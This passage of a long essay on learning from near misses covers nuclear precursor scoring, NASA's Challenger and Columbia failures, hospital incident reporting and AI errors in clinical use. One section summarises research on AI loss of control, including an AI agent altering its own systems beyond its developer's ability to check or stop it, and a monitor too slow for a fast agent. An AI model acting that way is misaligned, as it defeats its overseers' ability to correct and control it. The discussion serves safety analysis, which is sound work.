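or 5 in 1,000, which is 25 times higher and makes the event a significant precursor. Even a rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 would be enough to reach that threshold. At Davis-Besse in 1977, a single misleading level led the crew to weaken one safeguard, the pumps, and gave them less reason to look for the leak, which was the other. An analyst who multiplied the two failure rates as if they were independent would have made the event look much safer than it was.

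Often a safeguard is broken but nothing else has gone wrong yet. Analysts then estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over the whole time it lasted. Two cases in Hunter (2025), *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, show why the duration matters. Both involved a high-pressure system that injects cooling water. At Browns Ferry 2, in Alabama, the fault lasted 92 days and counted as a precursor. At Hatch 2, in Georgia, the system was out for about four hours, and analysts screened the event out.

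For a shutdown or a loss of power, the NRC uses a higher threshold at some plants so that routine shutdowns don't overwhelm the list. In March 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, scored 6 in a million but did not count because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

These numbers are less exact than they look. An NRC review of the programme's first study described the scores as "semi-quantitative" and reasonable for ranking events. A ranking is still much more useful than an unsorted set of reports, because it shows which few to read first.

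### What the programme has found

The first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, identified 52 significant precursors. According to the NRC, Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California and a fire at Browns Ferry stood out among the events behind the estimate of overall risk. Analysts later identified 109 precursors for 1982 and 1983 alone. Precursors have since become less frequent. The NRC counted 138 in the decade to 2018, and the total for the decade to 2024 was 74, which Hunter calls the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Some of the long decline occurred because the threshold has excluded most simple shutdowns since 1988.

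In 2024 plants filed 165 reports. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24, nine of which proved to be precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth, a failed emergency generator at Waterford, for which the plant had filed no report. The number of precursors varies a lot from year to year, and in 2019 the NRC found only two.

Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade to 2024 and takes this as a sign that oversight is working. This is fairly weak evidence, because two of the 74 precursors, both losses of power from the grid, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72. A regulator could halve the number of ordinary precursors and cut the total risk by less than a fifth. The number could also hold steady while one very dangerous event went unnoticed.

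### Davis-Besse again, 2002

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole in the steel around it. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that they found it by chance. The hole went through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless lining that was never meant to hold the pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

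Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked from cracked tubes and had probably been corroding the steel for several years. There were plenty of signs. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had to clean the air coolers inside the reactor building nine times in 1999, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. The deposits were reddish-brown, which the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, attributed to rust from the coolers themselves. FirstEnergy said afterwards that staff had recognised each problem but not what they meant together.

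The regulator also failed to act on the warning signs. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC's inspectors at the plant knew of acid deposits on the lid and of clogged air monitors. They did not understand how serious these signs could be, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have. NRC officials told the GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout the years when the steel was probably corroding. This rating led to fewer inspections, which made it harder to discover that the rating was wrong.

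After cracked tubes turned up at another plant, the NRC asked Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. It based this decision partly on a risk estimate that the GAO's consultants found was too low and lacked any analysis of uncertainty. Even this estimate was above the level the NRC normally accepted.

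The precursor programme scored the event only afterwards. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reported that the preliminary analysis went out for review in September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery. Researchers first had to study the damaged steel in a laboratory to estimate how likely it was to burst. The analysis also covered debris that could have blocked the supply of recirculated cooling water and a design flaw in the emergency pumps, both present at the same time. The plant would have needed both the water supply and the pumps if the lining had burst. The programme classified the event as a significant precursor, and it was still the most recent one in the NRC's report on the decade to 2018.

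The method is therefore useful for assessing a danger that somebody has already found. It could not reveal the hole, because no report described one. Finding the hole depended on someone connecting the rust, the deposits and the clogged monitors, and Perrow thought people would often recognize such connections only in hindsight.

### Could anyone score an AI near miss?

To score an event this way, analysts need a model of the paths to an accident, records of how often each part fails, and equipment that stays similar enough for old records to apply. By 2004 the NRC had models for all its plants, developed over more than twenty years. Even reactor models have missed some paths to an accident. The major risk study of the 1970s left out the type of control system that set off the 1977 event at Davis-Besse.

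For some AI dangers, the steps that lead to an accident have hardly been mapped. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which a developer can no longer check, reverse or stop an AI agent's changes to its own systems in time to prevent serious harm. It concludes that every stage of a step-by-step calculation breaks down, because there is no agreed list of the steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still too immature. AI-assisted hacking is easier to model, because security specialists already have a standard breakdown of how attacks proceed and decades of data on them.

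The deleted customer records from the first section would be easier still. An engineer could draw a short event tree with branches for the agent's wrong command, the permission check and the backup copy. A developer can also run the same agent through the same task thousands of times, which no one can do with a real reactor. But the failure rate measured this way would apply only to that model with those instructions and permissions, and the developer may replace the model within months. The safeguards may also be less independent than they look. If a second copy of the model checks the agent's work, both may make the same mistake, and multiplying their failure rates would repeat the error in the worked example.

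People have tried parts of the method. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which Simon Mylius used language models to read reports of AI incidents and suggest causes for a fault tree. This could speed up an investigation, but short public reports rarely contain enough detail to show which suggested cause was correct, and the tree has no failure rates. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for tracing an agent's failure to its training, its surroundings (such as the tools it could use) or its misreading of a request. They also specified the logs an investigator would need, which may prove the more useful part.

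Carlucci and colleagues decided against using fault trees and event trees to study loss of control. Analysts use these trees to look for a broken part and a clear starting event, but control might be lost gradually while every part works as designed. They instead tried three methods that examine who controls what, what information reaches them, and whether they can act in time. They applied these methods to an imaginary AI developer based on public documents. One weakness was that a monitor with a 30-minute delay may be too slow for an agent that works quickly. They also found that the public documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody with the matching power to restrict it, though someone inside a company may well have that power. They accept that other analysts could reach different results, and the methods produce no score.

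Developers might still be able to rank near misses roughly. After each one, a developer could record which safeguards had failed, which were left, and what the remaining ones had in common. This would distinguish an agent stopped by the first of four checks from one that got past three, though it would not give a trustworthy probability of an accident.

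## NASA: when survival is read as safety

Managers of NASA's space shuttle often treated a survived fault as evidence of safety, whereas under the nuclear regulator's method it counts as evidence of danger. Before each of the programme's two fatal accidents, shuttles had returned safely from several flights with the same kind of fault, and managers took those returns as grounds for flying again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: people repeatedly depart from a rule or design standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure comes to seem acceptable.

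### The O-rings before Challenger

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed.

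In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how this reasoning became routine. When a booster came back with damage, engineers treated it as a possible danger, studied it, decided the joint would still hold, and formally accepted the risk for the next flight. Each documented acceptance made the next one easier to justify. Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and she rejects the popular view that they broke them or knowingly gambled with lives.

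The damage got worse in 1985. In January, after a launch with the joints at about 53°F, engineers found that gas had blown past the first ring. In April, gas burned through the first ring of another joint and began to erode the second, so the backup was less reliable than it had seemed. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for one flight after another. In July, a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that the joint could lead to deaths. The memo complicates Vaughan's account because it shows that the damage did not seem normal to everyone.

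On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged the evidence because damage had also occurred on a warm flight, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger launched the next morning at about 36°F. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew.

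That evening the engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damage, compared with all four colder flights. Reviewers who study only near misses can therefore overlook a pattern that appears only when they compare those cases with uneventful ones.

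### Foam strikes before Columbia

The shuttle's large external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and the specifications prohibited it from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle. The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, had heat protection so delicate in places that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris struck the orbiter on the first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images.

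Staff gradually came to treat the strikes as damage to repair between flights rather than as a danger to the flight. They called a strike "in-family" if it resembled earlier ones they believed they understood.

A flight in December 1988 should have made it harder to read survival as safety. Debris from a booster hit Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. The gap happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The commander, Robert Gibson, later told the board that without the plate the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA changed the material on the booster and closed the case, although an internal team had also recommended looking for ways to eliminate sources of debris in general, which would have included the foam.

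Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near the point where the orbiter's nose joined the tank. The board found six cases of foam loss from this ramp before Columbia's last flight.

| Launch | Foam lost from the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an anomaly, repaired the orbiter, closed the case |
| January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches across | Declared an anomaly, made vent holes in the foam |
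| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Declared an anomaly; one office accepted the risk, another saw no safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | Assigned a study, did not declare an anomaly |

### The strike of October 2002

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis launched, a piece of the ramp hit one of the boosters and left a gouge about three inches deep. Cameras recorded the strike, and the team that reviewed launch pictures recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, a label that obliged NASA to fix the problem before the next launch or prove that it was no threat.

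The shuttle programme's managers declined. They asked the office responsible for the tank to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline then slipped past Columbia's flight as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that managers had grown used to foam loss and were also under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time.

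At a review on 31 October, the tank's manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The office started its count just after the previous loss that NASA knew of, which left one loss in 61 flights. It also included the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen a loss. That made one loss among 122 ramps, or 0.8%, which may be how the office reached its figure.

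The board, counting only flights with good enough pictures of the left ramp, found seven losses in 72, or about 10%, including Columbia's. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was

1 − 0.9² = 19%,

compared with about 2% on the safety office's figure.

The review classed foam loss as an "accepted risk", and the next shuttle flew. The papers for Columbia's readiness review did not discuss the October strike, because the rules required discussion of anomalies but not of assigned studies. All the evidence had reached people with the power to stop the launches, but because they had labelled the strike an assigned study rather than an anomaly, the rule that would have made them decide did not apply.

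Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. Foam from the ramp hit the left wing after 81.9 seconds, and analysts found the strike on film the next day. Staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and there were at least eight missed opportunities that might have revealed the damage, according to the board's text on Spaceflight Now. Managers did not pursue the pictures, partly because they had already accepted foam as a maintenance problem. In 1988, by contrast, mission control had learned of a strike on Atlantis and soon asked the crew to inspect the craft with a camera. On 1 February, hot gas entered Columbia's wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. Steven Wallace, a member of the board, told The Washington Times (2003) that a "success-based optimism" might have developed at NASA.

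### Experiments on near-miss bias

Schedules and budgets alone could explain both accidents. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people misread near misses even without such pressure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Participants read that the manager's mission had succeeded, narrowly escaped failure, or failed. According to the researchers' later account in *Harvard Business Review*, the manager had skipped checks to save time, and a design flaw then caused trouble. Whether the spacecraft could still send data depended on the sun's chance alignment.

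Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed. The NASA participants made the same mistake as the students. This shows that people judge decisions by their outcomes, but someone might praise a lucky manager and still insist on fixing the flaw.

A second set of experiments therefore measured what people did next. In one, students earned payoffs for running a simulated rover whose wheels could be damaged. The groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read about earlier near misses. According to Dillon and Tinsley, people who had read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which makes their choices harder to defend as a reasonable response to new evidence.

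Some near misses do frighten people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. A near miss leads to complacency when people see it as a disaster that did not happen, and to action when they see it as one that almost happened. If a hurricane leaves a house untouched, the owner may conclude that the house is safe. If a tree lands on the empty car outside, the owner is more likely to think about who could have been in it, though the storm may have been no more dangerous.

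On this account, the October 2002 strike was easy to misread because the foam hit a booster, the orbiter returned, and there was no hole in a wing.

Later studies by the same group found similar effects. In research summarised by Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public protected themselves less against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who read about a past hurricane that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past or who read about a near miss with obvious damage. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their overall appetite for risk.

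Most of these experiments used short hypothetical scenarios, and Dillon and Tinsley took part in all of them, so a large replication by other researchers would be valuable. Field evidence is more mixed. In a PreventionWeb account of the research, Dillon mentions a 1998 field study that found no "cry wolf" effect: residents did not start ignoring hurricane warnings after earlier false alarms. A false alarm is not quite the same as a near miss, but the result is a reason to doubt that every uneventful warning makes people complacent.

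### When survival is good evidence

It would be a mistake to conclude that people should never feel safer after surviving something. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that large pieces of foam are harmless and that each destroys the shuttle one time in five. They then see six large pieces strike without disaster. If foam were dangerous, the chance of that would be 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. By Bayes' rule, which adjusts a belief according to how well it predicted the evidence, the probability that foam is dangerous falls from 50% to

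0.26 / (1 + 0.26) ≈ 21%.

The engineers are rational to feel safer, but they should still expect about a 4% chance (21% × 1/5) that the next large strike destroys the shuttle, which doesn't justify flying without repairs. The calculation also assumes that the strikes were comparable, and damage from a piece that hits a booster is very weak evidence of what the same piece would do to a wing.

The error is worse when the event itself was not supposed to happen. Suppose the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the tanks have a defect. A defective tank sheds a large piece of foam on one flight in ten, a sound tank does so on one flight in 1,000, and any large piece has a one in five chance of destroying the shuttle. A flight then sheds a large piece and lands safely. A manager who records only the safe landing should lower the probability of a defect slightly, to 4.9%. Recording the foam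 as well should raise it to 84%, because a defect makes shedding a large piece 100 times more likely.

These figures are invented, but the two managers resemble the two sides of the argument over the O-rings. A near miss contains the bad news that something went wrong and some good news that it did no harm this time. People with near-miss bias mostly count the good news. AI developers also have to decide what to count, as in the 2026 decision not to stop an evaluation, which a later section covers.

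Surviving a risk is sometimes no evidence that the risk is low. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is no comfort before the next. A player who knows how many chambers are loaded learns nothing about the odds by surviving. A long record of safe flights can also mislead. If foam destroyed one flight in 100, a programme would still have about a one in three chance of completing 112 flights without such a loss.

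### Remedies at NASA

A simple remedy is to stop after each near miss and ask what would have happened with worse luck. The 2012 experiments support this indirectly, since people take more care when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon-Merrill (2020) adds that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, and that the story told with them matters. But persuading a review board with a launch date is much harder than changing a sentence in a scenario. Someone also has to work out the answer. In 2002 NASA had no process that required engineers to update a hazard analysis after an anomaly, so nobody had to calculate what the foam would have done to a wing.

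Leaders can also make near misses easier to recognise. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study, co-authored by Madsen, of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised a project's importance, and when they emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. This is better evidence than a scenario because it comes from real missions, but it does not show that recognising more near misses reduced mission failures.

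The Columbia board also recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules, to control waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. Under that arrangement, the managers who wanted to launch in November 2002 could not have decided whether the October strike was an anomaly.

NASA set up a version of this authority and soon revised it. The first shuttle to fly after Columbia, in July 2005, lost another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. This time NASA treated the miss as luck and stopped flights for almost a year. Before the next launch, the chief engineer and the head of safety both advised against flying because of foam on another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, but that doesn't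 show who was right.

The disagreement at least reached the person in charge in plain terms. It is harder to say whether the reforms made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it would have had about a 67% chance of doing so at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights.

The habits seem to have returned with Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had a close call on an uncrewed test in 2019 and thruster failures on another in 2022 (NASASpaceflight, 2026). In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the space station, and several thrusters failed on the approach. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX craft nine months after their launch. At first NASA let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself. In February 2026 it reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also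 includes Challenger and Columbia. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* (Wattles, 2026) quotes NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, calling the self-investigation "inconsistent with NASA safety culture".

The investigators described leadership as "overly risk-tolerant", according to KIOS's *NASA chief blasts Boeing, space agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026), and made 61 recommendations. Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he took over, which is easier than criticising his own. Still, NASA gave its most serious label to a flight on which nobody died, after the crew were safely home, whereas in October 2002 managers had refused to apply a much weaker one.

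NASA's recent Moon flights are a more encouraging case. In 2022 the heat shield on the uncrewed Artemis I capsule lost charred material in a way engineers had not predicted. They investigated the cause and changed the re-entry path before sending a crew on Artemis II. After the four astronauts returned safely in 2026, engineers still analysed the shield in detail, and NASA (2026) reported in October that it had performed as expected.

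## Hospitals: many reports, less learning, and now AI errors

Hospitals receive far too many reports to investigate each one at length, as NASA could with one damaged heat shield. They took the idea of incident reporting largely from aviation, and it spread widely after the US Institute of Medicine drew attention to deaths from medical mistakes in *To Err Is Human* (1999).

England's National Health Service (NHS) recorded 804,069 patient safety incidents between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). That is about 268,000 a month, whereas the airlines' system, ASRS, averaged 11,000 a month in 2025. The NHS counts anything unexpected that harmed or could have harmed a patient, so its "incidents" include near misses. Where staff graded the harm, 64% of incidents caused no physical harm and 30% caused only a little. In the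 United States, the patient safety non-profit ECRI (2026) says the collection it runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices holds more than 8 million reports.

### How much harm goes unrecorded

Hospitals still fail to record much of the harm they do. The best US evidence comes from the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which checks on federal health programmes. Its reviewers read the records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. They found 299 events in which care harmed a patient, and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked these up.

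HHS OIG published the hospitals' answers in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals replied about 266 of the events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and OIG could not tell what had happened with the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals found most of the captured events without staff reports, most often by reviewing medical records or through systems that monitor patients in real time.

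OIG had enough information on 48 of the captured events to see what followed. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If the remaining captured events went the same way, the share of harmful events that led to an improvement was

94/266 × 11/48 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%, which is close to the 10% that the invented figures in the first section gave. Since these were events in which a patient came to harm, hospitals probably act on an even smaller share of near misses.

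Most of the missed events were missed at recognition, the second of the five steps. Staff did not think of 46% of them as harm, often because the event was a known complication or side effect. They could not separate another 20% from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. About one in six were events of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Hospitals were no better at capturing serious harm than temporary harm.

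Calling an event a "known complication" can have the same effect as NASA's "in-family" label for foam strikes, because staff expect the event and stop asking about it. But a known complication may still be preventable. In 2022 OIG judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm it found.

Requiring hospitals to report harm did not ensure that they did. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and they reported five of those, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). One of the other ten was a death that OIG's physician attributed to a five-day delay in surgery. The hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had reported it.

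Hospitals seem to have improved since 2012, when OIG found that they missed 86% of harmful events. OIG has now recommended that federal agencies agree on a common definition of harm, and they have accepted this. It also recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for harm. Medicare's administrators neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation lapsed in November 2025 without anyone carrying it out.

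Staff reports alone capture much less than OIG's 35%. In *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting*, Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues reviewed 14 studies that checked such reports against the Global Trigger Tool, a method in which reviewers search medical records for clues to possible harm and then closely examine the records that contain them. On average, only 7% of the harmful events the reviewers found also appeared in the hospital's reporting system. The studies were of middling quality, with a mean score of 26.7 out of 48. Their results ranged from 0% to 37%, but 12 of the 14 were below 10%.

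Record reviews also miss events. In one of these studies, reviewers missed 19 of the 21 harmful events that staff had reported. Record reviews are also poorly suited to finding near misses, because a nurse who notices the wrong syringe and puts it back has no reason to write that in the patient's notes. In an Australian intensive care unit, only staff reports revealed near misses and equipment faults. A hospital that wants to learn from near misses therefore needs staff reports, even though they are a very poor way to count harm.

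### Does reporting make patients safer?

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, reviewed 43 studies, 35 of which examined what reporting achieved. They found some evidence that hospitals had changed procedures after reports, but little evidence that patients had fared better or that managers had dealt with the underlying causes of errors. They chose studies for relevance and did not grade them with a standard quality checklist. Many of the studies described improvement work in a single department. People who write up their own projects usually have some success to describe, so the shortage of good results is more telling than it would be in neutral trials.

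In a later review, *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals*, Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues (2022) examined what hospitals did with their reports. They gathered 41 studies covering 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals. Only 15 of the studies described any action to prevent a repeat. Some hospitals may have acted without the researchers mentioning it, but the omission suggests that even people who study these systems pay more attention to the reports than to what hospitals do in response.

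The studies gave 118 examples of such actions, and Goekcimen and colleagues rated 27% of them as strong, meaning they depended little on anyone's memory. Making a syringe pump easier to operate is a strong action, whereas asking a second nurse to check its settings is weak because the nurse may forget on a busy night.

Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in the reporting forms took up the equivalent of 1,184 NHS employees doing nothing else.

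The psychologist Carl Macrae thinks medicine copied the wrong part of aviation's system. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), he argues that a report is only a prompt for an investigation, and that airlines had decades of practice at investigating before they began to collect reports in large numbers. Hospitals built the databases without the investigators, and Macrae writes that "we collect too much and do too little."

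Hospitals ask staff to report everything and celebrate when the total rises, while airline investigators worry that too many reports will make the important ones hard to find. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in one English dataset. A hospital that receives its thousandth report of an ordinary fall has a good reporting culture but learns little from that report. Hospital reports also often go to the staff's own managers, who may have reasons to keep bad news from going further, whereas airline reports typically go to an independent safety team that answers to the board.

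Macrae would have hospitals specify which events they most want reported, keep a catch-all category for surprises, and put the effort they save into investigation. In a published reply, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from English and Welsh primary care agreed that more reports should not be the goal and saw more value in seeking reports from particular groups. In the studies reviewed by Goekcimen and colleagues that gave the reporter's profession, nurses wrote 84% of the reports and doctors wrote 5%, so dangers that mainly doctors see could easily be missing.

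Macrae's diagnosis is convincing, but the comparison probably flatters aviation, where the FAA left Route 4 in place despite having experienced investigators.

Woodier's review found no evidence that learning from near misses had made patients safer. Woodier began by asking how healthcare could best learn from them and, as the research went on, also asked whether it should try at all. Interviews with 17 patient-safety leads in the NHS and 35 people in other industries suggested that hospitals lacked effective ways to handle near misses and were reluctant to learn from outsiders. They also disagreed about what a near miss was. Woodier counts an event as a near miss only if it didn't reach a patient. If a patient swallows the wrong tablet and comes to no harm, Woodier would call that an incident, though many reporting systems would call it a near miss.

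Woodier does not tell hospitals to give up near-miss reporting. In other industries, near misses seemed useful as one of several sources of information within a wider safety management system, which the NHS did not have. This is a weaker case than advocates of near-miss reporting usually make, but it fits the evidence better. A hospital with a backlog of serious incidents to investigate would probably do more good by clearing it than by asking for more near-miss reports.

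### Why a rising count is ambiguous

As with the airlines' reports, a rising total can mean more errors or more willingness to report them. Suppose a ward makes 1,000 errors a year and reports 10% of them. A new manager cuts errors to 600 a year and persuades staff to report 30%. Reports rise from 100 to 180 even though the ward makes 40% fewer errors.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, came across this problem in research published in 1996. She compared eight nursing units in two hospitals and expected the better-led teams to make fewer drug errors. Investigators collected data on errors over six months, and staff completed a questionnaire about their team and its manager. The units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates.

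Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about mistakes and did not necessarily make more of them. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. The units the assistant judged most open tended to have the highest recorded error rates. Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody could know how many errors each had made, so the study does not prove that the well-led teams were safer. It does show that a manager who punishes a unit for a high error count may be punishing the most honest one.

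The same ambiguity affects comparisons between hospitals. In early 2026, NHS trusts that run general hospitals recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. Their patients differ, but one trust is unlikely to have been nearly 14 times as dangerous as another. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate a more open culture. Regulators have nevertheless used such reports to assess hospitals' safety, as Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* Macrae points out that this gives hospitals a reason to manipulate the numbers.

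Emerson Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, increased its safety reports by 500%, according to TechTarget's *How a Mass. health system boosted patient safety reporting by 500%*. The group worked to build a just culture and gave staff software to track what happened to their reports. Christi Barney, the executive in charge of patient safety, had heard staff complain that reports disappeared into a "black hole". Barney now reads new reports every day and brings in people who can explain them, such as a pharmacist when a patient received medicine late.

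Near-miss reporting rose from 18% to 58%. Emerson now receives 600 reports for every 100 it received before. If the percentages are shares of all reports, near-miss reports would have risen from 18 to 348, about 19-fold, and all others from 82 to 252, about threefold. It is very unlikely that three times as many errors were reaching patients, so most of the increase must come from greater willingness to report.

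That is an achievement, and the larger share of near misses suggests that staff now report events they could easily have kept quiet about. But TechTarget gives no starting number and no figures on harm, so we can't tell whether Emerson's patients are safer. Emerson could find out by having reviewers check a random sample of medical records every year, as OIG did.

### AI errors in clinical use

Hospitals are now adding AI to this system. In a survey that ECRI published in August 2026, 31% of the 124 respondents had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, followed by decision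 aids built into patients' electronic records, and chatbots for clinicians.

The survey is too small to support firm conclusions. Even if ECRI had chosen its respondents at random, the 31% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Most respondents managed quality, safety, risk or compliance, so they may not have heard about errors that doctors corrected themselves. The percentages are also of respondents, not outputs, so they don't measure how often the tools go wrong. The most useful figure may be the 35% who couldn't say whether they had seen a wrong output in the past year. If safety specialists can't tell, busy doctors will probably find it hard too.

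ECRI announced the survey along with a way to report AI errors, including near misses. Since 1972 it has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical devices, which now also covers wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour by AI tools. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious hazards. This is closer to what Macrae recommends than a database alone would be. But ECRI, like NASA with its airline reports, can't order anyone to fix a hazard. The reports also won't show how often AI tools fail unless hospitals record how often they use them.

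Medical device reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show how hard it can be to identify AI's part in an event. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that about 25% of the events might have involved the AI. Another 35% of the reports had too little information to tell. These devices can also fail for other reasons, such as a loose cable, and the person reporting the failure may not know which part caused it.

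### Why a clinician may not report an AI error

Suppose an AI scribe writes that a patient takes 50 mg of a drug when the patient said 15. The doctor notices, corrects the figure and signs the note. The doctor probably sees this as editing rather than a near miss, and after making ten such corrections a day may come to see them as a normal part of using the tool.

If the doctor does not notice the AI scribe's mistake, it becomes part of a note with the doctor's name on it. Anyone who finds it later may assume the doctor misheard or mistyped. The hospital would then record it as a human error, if at all, and nobody would examine the scribe.

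Errors in diagnosis are even harder to recognise. When software misses a tumour on a scan, nothing happens at the time, and the patient may not learn of the tumour for a year. By then the doctors may not remember that software read the scan, and they may reasonably wonder whether anyone could have seen the tumour so early. Hibbert and colleagues note that hospital reporting systems consistently under-record diagnostic errors. This problem predates AI. Many AI tools also assist doctors, who file few reports.

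The resulting reports could be misleading, as some invented figures show. Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in one note out of 200, and a hospital uses it for 10,000 notes. Of the 50 errors, doctors catch 45 and report one in 20 of those. The hospital receives about two reports, and none about the five errors that remain in patients' records, which are the most likely to hurt somebody. Encouraging doctors to report more of the errors they catch wouldn't reveal those five.

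Hospitals could find some of these errors without waiting for reports. If they keep the scribe's original draft, a program can compare it with the signed note and pick out changes to doses, allergies or diagnoses. This would create a record of near misses from the corrections that doctors make without reporting them. To find errors the doctor also missed, someone would have to check a sample of signed notes against recordings of the consultations, which the hospital would need to have kept with the patients' consent.

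## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

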